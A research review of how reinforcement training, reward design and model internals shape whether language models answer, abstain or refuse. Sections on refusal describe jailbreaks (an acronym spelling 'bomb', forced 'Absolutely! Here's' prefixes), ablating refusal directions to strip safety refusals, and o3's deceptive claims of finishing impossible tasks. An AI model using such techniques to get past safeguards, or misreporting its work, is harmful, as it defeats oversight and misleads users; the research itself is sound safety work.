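Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then gave them questions that have no answer. All four models abstained less often after this training, even though every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and on 8% after it.

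They then trained the same models with 10% of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by removing or altering information in solvable problems. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The problem asks which number was erased, but doesn't give the first number or how many there are. A model with the ordinary training assumed 18 numbers and answered 37. That is correct if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but if they run from 1 to 69, the erased number is 7. After training with unsolvable problems, the model identified the information as insufficient and abstained.

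In the table, the first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for training with 10% unsolvable problems.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Right on school maths (GSM8K) | Right on competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
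| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

After a modest change to the training data, the three larger models went from almost always guessing to frequently abstaining. They still solved most of the school problems, so they had not begun to abstain on all mathematics. The smallest model abstained reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unsolvable. Larger shares of unsolvable problems reduced accuracy on solvable ones more, and at 50% Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

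The factual questions are weaker evidence than they look. They include "Where are all aliens located?", which nobody can answer, whereas most hallucinations concern facts that someone knows and the model doesn't. Shi and colleagues did not test factual questions that the models could answer, so a model that replied "I don't know" to nearly every factual question would also score 99%. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations in the training data and found about 13% unsuitable, so the training may sometimes have rewarded abstention on solvable problems.

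### The rise from o1 to o3

OpenAI (2025) reported a similar result for two commercial reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in the system card it released with them on 16 April 2025. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model. On PersonQA, a test that asks for publicly available facts about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

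| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions, as in OpenAI's later figures for SimpleQA. If so, o3 answered 29 more questions out of every 100 than o1 did, with a net 12 more right and 17 more wrong, so it had not become less knowledgeable. The gap in hallucination rates between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, at 44% and 51%, while o4-mini's rate was 79%.

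OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It also wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. Rewarding only correct answers would tend to produce the change from o1 to o3, which resembles what Shi and colleagues found. But OpenAI had also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the reward was responsible.

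### A reward for accurate confidence

Instead of paying a model to abstain, developers can pay it to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, with the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term gives the usual point for a right answer. The second, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and "correct". A model that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 points if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

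Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for different statements of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

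Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get the maximum of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some other confidence penalties would bring this problem back. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest 20% guess would score about −0.30 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues avoid this because the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

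The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack evidence. They then compared the resulting model with a copy trained with the correctness reward alone, both on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions.

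| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 0.37 means 37 percentage points. The discrimination figure is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures for the correctness reward on HotpotQA are what a model would get if it were right 63% of the time and claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The added term removed most of that overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage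 point.

Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking for more reflection did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. Including the full analysis more than doubled the length of its responses, and accuracy figures don't reflect that extra computation.

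With this method, a model still answers every question, so a developer who wanted it to abstain would have to hide answers below some level of confidence. Discrimination of 0.68 means that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one about a third of the time, counting ties as half, so any threshold that catches most mistakes would also hide many right answers.

### Why rewards for abstaining can backfire

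The most direct approach is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) reports that Wei and colleagues reduced hallucination by 19.1% with a three-way reward. But according to *KARL* (2026), the same fixed scheme can make a model abstain far too often early in training and never recover.

A common training algorithm has the model write several responses to each question, then makes a response more likely if it scores above the group's average. Suppose six of eight responses to a hard question are wrong and two abstain. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions score above it and become more likely. A right answer would score higher still, but the group doesn't contain one. If the model eventually abstains in all eight responses, every score equals the average and the responses provide no training signal. The model has then stopped attempting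 questions it might have learned to solve with practice.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal: even if a scoring rule gives the right behaviour the highest reward, training may never reach it. The paper's remedy is close to Damani and colleagues' reward, but requires the point for correctness to outweigh the confidence term. Damani and colleagues weight the two equally, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, barely more than one that is certain to be wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on the combination of correctness and Brier score.

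Other designs let the model abstain but vary the reward for doing so. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and sets the reward for abstaining at one minus an adjusted estimate of the agent's chance of answering correctly. If that estimate is 20%, the reward is 0.8 for abstaining and 0.2 on average for answering. If it is 80%, the rewards are reversed. A further penalty, adjusted for each batch of questions, guards against the collapse that *KARL* describes.

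*TIAR* describes a scheme by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and the model earns 2t − 1 for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with a chance *c* of being right earns 2c − 1 on average. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining exactly when *c* is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state this confidence threshold, and the scheme builds it into the training reward.

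### How far the gains carry over

OpenAI changed its training after o3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection. In others, the search tool was broken or the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

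The improvement was largest on tests that resembled this training. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive when browsing tools were broken, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. The share fell from 87% to 9% when images were missing, and from 47% to 17% on programming tasks. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers a wider range of unanswerable or poorly specified questions. On that benchmark, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The two models differ in more than this training, but the contrast suggests that learning to admit one kind of failure carries over only partly to others.

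Gains on factual questions also varied. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 in typical ChatGPT conversations with web search available. An automatic grader judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 75% of the claims they checked. On SimpleQA without web access, the hallucination rate fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking. Although gpt-5-thinking has more knowledge than the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, it made more mistakes because it answered about 95% of the questions, while the smaller model abstained on about half.

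The number of right answers a model loses by abstaining varies widely. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones, while Gekhman and colleagues' model lost about 7 right answers and avoided 35 wrong ones. On solvable problems, Shi and colleagues' models mostly lost between 0 and 5 points of accuracy, and up to 10 on AMC 2023. Some loss is unavoidable unless a model can tell exactly which of its guesses are wrong.

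The controlled experiments support the view that much guessing is a trained habit. Shi and colleagues taught their models no new facts and only rewarded them for abstaining on some problems. The three larger models went from almost never abstaining on unanswerable questions to abstaining at least 70% of the time. But a model that has dropped the habit in one subject may keep part of it in another. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. When they trained on mathematics instead, the error on other subjects was 0.25, about half that of a model rewarded only for correctness, and accuracy on those subjects was 1.6 points lower. They acknowledge that their models could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

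Abstention can also develop quickly. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the two models that had already learned to follow instructions often reached a high, stable abstention rate within the first 50 training steps. That seems fast for learning to recognise unsolvable problems from scratch. These models may already have had some internal signal that information was missing, and the reward may have taught them to act on it.

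## How a model's internals decide between answering and declining

Researchers can look for such a signal directly, because they can record every number a model computes when they run it on their own computers. Some studies test what these numbers predict. Others change the numbers while the model runs to see whether it then answers or declines.

### Reading and altering activations

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. For example, if the 5th number tends to be higher and the 80th lower when a text mentions a famous person, that combination is part of a direction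 for fame.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, gives the standard form:

p = σ(w · u)

*u* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the probability of a hallucination is 82%. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on answers they have marked as right or wrong. They can run the probe before the model starts its answer, in time to prevent a mistake, or afterwards as a check.

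A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled answers. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

In this formula, *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a direction, each *a* is the amount of that direction, and *b* is constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so most of the amounts are zero for any given text. Researchers call each direction a feature. They read the texts that activate it and label it by what those texts have in common. The label is a human judgement and may be wrong.

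Steering means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction to *x*. If raising a "famous person" feature makes a model answer questions it would otherwise decline, the feature can affect whether the model answers. A probe can't show this, because it only reads the activations.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing a particular word. Because the substitute is imperfect, the resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested this hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

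### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude with questions about an unknown person, Michael Batkin. Claude continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a base model might, when they left out the usual chat formatting. When they asked the question with that formatting, so that Claude answered as a chat assistant, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

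The tracing suggests that declining is the assistant's default. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation with a user. "Unknown name" features also provide input to this group, and they seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

A question about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activates features specific to him. Those features activate a "known answer" group, which suppresses the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups, leaving no strong alternative to the word "Basketball".

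The researchers tested this account by raising or lowering the activation of each group of features. The table shows what Claude was most likely to write first and gives the strength of each change as a multiple of ordinary activation.

| Question about | Change | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | An apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" raised (5×) | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, an apology 9% |
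| Batkin | "Unknown name" suppressed (−20×) | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" raised (20×) | An apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" suppressed (−20×) | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", 91% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" raised (20×) | Basketball 99% |

Most of the results fit. Raising "known answer" gave Claude no information about Batkin, but it made Claude name a sport. The exception is the last row, where raising "unknown name" should have made Claude decline but didn't. The changes were also much larger than any that occur naturally, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

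The same features help explain a hallucination that arose without any steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper.

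Claude also declined when the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name activated none of those features. After they raised the features to 15 times their ordinary level, Claude described him as an American author and credited him with a book called "The Batson Principle".

The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the fact the user wants. When a person is completely obscure, the name is unfamiliar and the fact is usually missing too, so the model declines. The risk of a made-up answer is greatest when the model recognizes a person or subject but hasn't learned the particular detail. GPT-4o seems to have made this kind of error when it invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation but got the university and general subject right, although Lindsey and colleagues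 studied only Claude.

Post-training a model to say "I don't know" about people it doesn't recognize can work well and still leave it guessing about famous people, because recognizing a name turns off the model's default of declining to answer.

How widely the account applies is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human work even when the prompt has only tens of words. Tracing a few prompts can show that a mechanism exists, but not what share of hallucinations it causes.

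### Known and unknown names in open models

A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had provided evidence from more names and other models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between.

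They found features that were active almost exclusively for one group or the other, mostly in the middle layers. One was active for "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished the groups for all four kinds of name, so the model doesn't need separate familiarity checks for films and cities. The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often for these songs.

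The researchers then steered the conversational version of the smaller Gemma model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it declined to answer some. Raising the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all, while removing that feature's influence made it decline far fewer. Raising the "known" feature reduced the number it declined only slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer once the researchers raised the "known" feature.

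The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also required a strong intervention, about twice the overall size of the activations at that point in the model. An intervention that strong can show that a feature can cause abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the feature normally does.

For the Gemma models, Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, an existing set of autoencoders trained on the base models, which had not yet been post-trained. The features these autoencoders found still controlled abstention in the conversational model. The researchers infer that pretraining produces a signal of familiarity and that post-training connects it to abstention. This would help explain how quickly two of Shi and colleagues' models learned to abstain. It would also explain why a base model has the signal but still guesses about a person it doesn't recognize, since pretraining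 doesn't train it to decline.

The familiarity features also affect recall. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and raising the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones. Raising the feature may therefore make the model both less able to produce the fact and more likely to decline.

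The model's answers about its own knowledge did not reliably reflect these features. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown person or title, it was biased towards "yes". Raising the "unknown" feature for familiar names made "yes" less likely, so the feature somewhat affects these answers, but not enough to make them accurate.

### Signals that predict an error

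Familiarity with Karpathy's name isn't enough to distinguish the questions about him that a model can answer from those it can't. That requires a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the conversational Gemma models, using only questions that the model had attempted. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best feature, measured before the answer began, was more active for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time (a discrimination of 0.73). In other text, the same feature was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as news that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

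The model therefore had some internal signal of an error but made the error anyway. Penalties for wrong answers depend on such a signal. It exists for short factual questions, but with a score of 0.73, it fails to distinguish many mistakes from correct answers.

Trained probes have reached much higher scores. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report a discrimination of 0.952 for a simple probe tested on three models with about 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The probe matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. Nearly all of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct examples, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

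Even 0.952 would leave many false alarms. A probe with that score could catch 90% of wrong answers and also flag 14% of right ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers were wrong, that probe would flag 90 wrong answers and 126 right ones. If the model abstained whenever the probe flagged an answer, it would withhold more right answers than wrong ones. The score also comes from controlled pairs of examples, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to that setting. Everyday replies don't come in such pairs and may mix several claims, so probes could do considerably worse on them.

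*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes with methods that ask the same question several times and look for disagreement. It tested 12 combinations of model and question set, using models compressed to save memory. In every combination, the best probe scored at least 0.367 higher than the best repeated-question method. No repeated-question method scored above 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

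That gap probably overstates the general advantage of probes. Repeating a question does expose some hallucinations. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The paper also reports probe scores of at least 0.997 on all three models in one set of results. Scores this high can mean that the probe is detecting a superficial difference between the right and wrong examples, such as their wording, rather than truth.

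A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies errors. If models make more mistakes about obscure towns, a probe could predict mistakes from a signal for obscurity, even if the model never uses that signal to choose between answering and abstaining. Lee and colleagues showed that the probe depended on their direction when they removed it. To show that the model also depends on it, researchers would have to change the direction and find that the model's answers change.

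### Refusing harmful requests

Circuit tracing gives a different picture of how a model refuses harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Claude refused, though it will write an advertisement for either one alone. The chemicals' names activated features for the danger of mixing them, which activated general "harmful request" features, and these led to the refusal.

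The features for particular dangers were mostly active on text like that used in pretraining, while the "harmful request" features were mostly active in conversations with a user. Autoencoder-like dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that safety training then connects them to a general response. In Ferrando and colleagues' account of abstention, post-training also gives an existing signal a new use.

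But the defaults seem to be opposite. In Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude declines a factual question unless it recognises the subject, but complies with a request unless it recognises a harm. It therefore complies with a harmful request when it fails to recognise the danger.

One jailbreak in the study shows how that can happen. The user gave a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked how to make one. Claude assembled the word letter by letter, and the tracing found no internal representation of the whole word before it appeared in the reply. Claude then started to comply, and refused only when it began a new sentence. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature as soon as the word appeared, Claude could refuse at once, so the refusal mechanism worked but had received its input too late.

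Earlier work had made refusal look simpler. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests and treated the difference as a "refusal direction". When they suppressed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The result implied that much of what safety training achieves in these models depends on a small, accessible part of their internals.

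Later studies have kept that finding but revised its interpretation, partly by showing that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, found families of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. These families had up to five dimensions, so up to five independent directions and their mixtures all had the effect. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found several dozen influential refusal features in Claude across 200 harmful prompts, and these features fell into loosely related groups.

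Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they followed harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, in words such as "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, steering along it should have changed the answer too.

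Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal mostly intact. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The researchers used this signal to build a detector of harmful requests, which did about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model built for the same task. As with the errors that Gemma made despite a warning signal, a model can carry relevant information that its reply doesn't reflect. Safety training can therefore fail because a model doesn't detect harm, or because it detects harm and still doesn't refuse.

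In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of refusal and abstention. They calculated separate directions for 11 categories of declining, including requests for help with crimes, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's capabilities. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the categories for missing information or ability formed another.

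Suppressing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals. But the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinable answer or were beyond its abilities. Abstention therefore depends partly on something that isn't involved in safety refusal.

Raising any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect. The model declined more harmful requests and, at nearly the same rate, more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, with one producing a statement of policy and another a request for more detail. Joad and colleagues also found a core of features shared across the categories and others specific to each.

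A model might therefore detect ignorance and harm separately but use some of the same mechanisms to decline. Alternatively, a strong push in any of these directions might overwhelm the differences between them. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They do not claim that their interventions show what causes a refusal in ordinary use.

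## Tests of whether hallucination and jailbreaks share a cause

A model that invents a birthday and a model that explains how to build a weapon have both answered when they should have declined. If the two failures share a cause, persistent hallucination is direct evidence about safety training; otherwise, it is at best an analogy.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's", which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request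 in an unusual encoding but fail to refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

Both ideas extend to hallucination. A general pressure to comply could make a model guess at a fact as well as help with a crime. Training to abstain may not carry over to unfamiliar questions, such as the altered riddle about the surgeon. Hallucination and refusal may also depend on some of the same components inside the model.

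These explanations predict different results. If a general pressure to comply causes both failures, weakening it should reduce both. If the two behaviours merely share components, changing one should affect the other, but could increase or reduce it. Mismatched generalisation doesn't require a shared component, because two separate habits could each fail on inputs their training didn't cover. Experiments that alter a model's internals therefore can't rule it out.

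### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are under a general pressure to satisfy requests, even at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. They call this over-compliance, and they looked for it in the individual neurons of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

They began by asking each model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each and with some randomness. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the actual answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" wouldn't blur the comparison. For each of these words, the researchers calculated how much each neuron contributed to its layer:

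contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of the whole layer's output

They then trained a classifier with one weight per neuron to separate the answer words of wrong replies from everything else. (The printed formula reverses the labels for right and wrong answers, but the text doesn't.) The training minimised

classification error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

where each *w* is a neuron's weight and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because every non-zero weight adds to the penalty, the classifier ignores any neuron that doesn't improve its predictions enough. This method is called sparse regression. The neurons left with positive weights, which are more active when an answer is wrong, are the "H-Neurons". Gao and colleagues chose λ partly by suppressing the selected neurons and checking that the model still did well on TriviaQA.

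The method selected less than 0.1% of neurons in every model, including about 35 out of 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how often the classifier correctly labelled a new answer as right or wrong. Each cell gives the figure for randomly chosen neurons, then the figure for an equal number of H-Neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Web questions (NQ-Open) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Invented entities |
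|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% → 76.9% | 59.7% → 70.7% | 56.0% → 71.0% | 56.9% → 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% → 78.4% | 56.1% → 71.5% | 59.4% → 75.5% | 80.9% → 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% → 70.1% | 53.0% → 63.3% | 52.9% → 66.0% | 50.6% → 43.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% → 81.0% | 56.8% → 71.3% | 52.8% → 69.5% | 57.4% → 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% → 83.6% | 58.5% → 68.6% | 61.8% → 72.0% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
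| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% → 82.7% | 58.9% → 67.2% | 66.9% → 74.3% | 69.6% → 96.7% |

The last column uses questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap", so any confident answer is a hallucination. The classifier did well on these for five models, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was right only 43.1% of the time, less often than a classifier using random neurons. What the neurons detect in Llama's wrong trivia answers doesn't carry over to its answers about things that don't exist.

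Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance. They asked questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers, and gave the model misleading passages to answer from. They challenged its correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They also asked 390 forbidden questions, each inside a jailbreak prompt.

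Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger. But some models became less compliant at intermediate factors on false premises and harmful requests, and Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes activations outside their normal range.

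This experiment is the most direct evidence for a shared cause, because one intervention changed both harmful compliance and behaviours closer to hallucination. But the test with misleading passages fits the argument poorly. Its designers score an answer as correct if it follows the supplied text, even when the text is false, while Gao and colleagues count the same answer as over-compliance. A user who wants a faithful summary would agree with the designers. Gao and colleagues also do not report scaling randomly chosen neurons, so disturbing any neurons might have produced some of the change.

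They also found that the classifiers still worked on the base models, and that post-training had mostly changed the H-Neurons' weights less than other neurons' weights. They conclude that the neurons originate in pretraining, which agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that base models already have a signal of familiarity. But a pretraining origin makes "over-compliance" an awkward name, since a base model has not been trained to satisfy users. In the base model, these neurons may promote plausible continuations, a tendency that becomes compliance only after post-training.

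### Replications and critiques

Two papers in 2026 retested the H-Neurons. Both confirmed that such neurons can predict wrong answers but cast doubt on whether the neurons cause those answers.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained hallucination classifiers on each of six subjects in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' discrimination scores averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it rated right answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones 79% of the time.

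They infer that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. But not all of their tests measure hallucination. The financial test asks whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment, and the code test asks whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label on these tests is an error, but hardly an invented fact. When there are only two possible answers, a classifier can also predict errors by detecting which answer the model gave. For example, if a model calls too many programs flawed, "yes" is a sign of error on the code test but may be a sign of a correct answer on another test.

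Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested only factual questions and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on web questions. The signal seems to transfer between sets of short factual questions but not to every task on which a model can be wrong.

They also found that the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. If two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier could use either one equally well, but the penalty discourages using both. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the method had left out. No neuron appeared in all three selections. The H-Neurons are better understood as a sample from a larger group than as a special set of hallucination neurons.

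Both papers then changed the neurons' activations and measured wrong answers, which Gao and colleagues' four compliance tests don't measure directly. Vaddi and Vaddi tested three models on 200 new questions per subject. Setting the activations to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not, by themselves, a way to control it.

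Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect when they set nine neurons to zero. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they zeroed random neurons in the same layers. They take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But if the neurons caused hallucination, removing them should have prevented some wrong answers. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%, so general disturbance may explain both drops. Alternatively, the model may have abstained more often, which would lower its score because "I don't know" counts as incorrect. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities.

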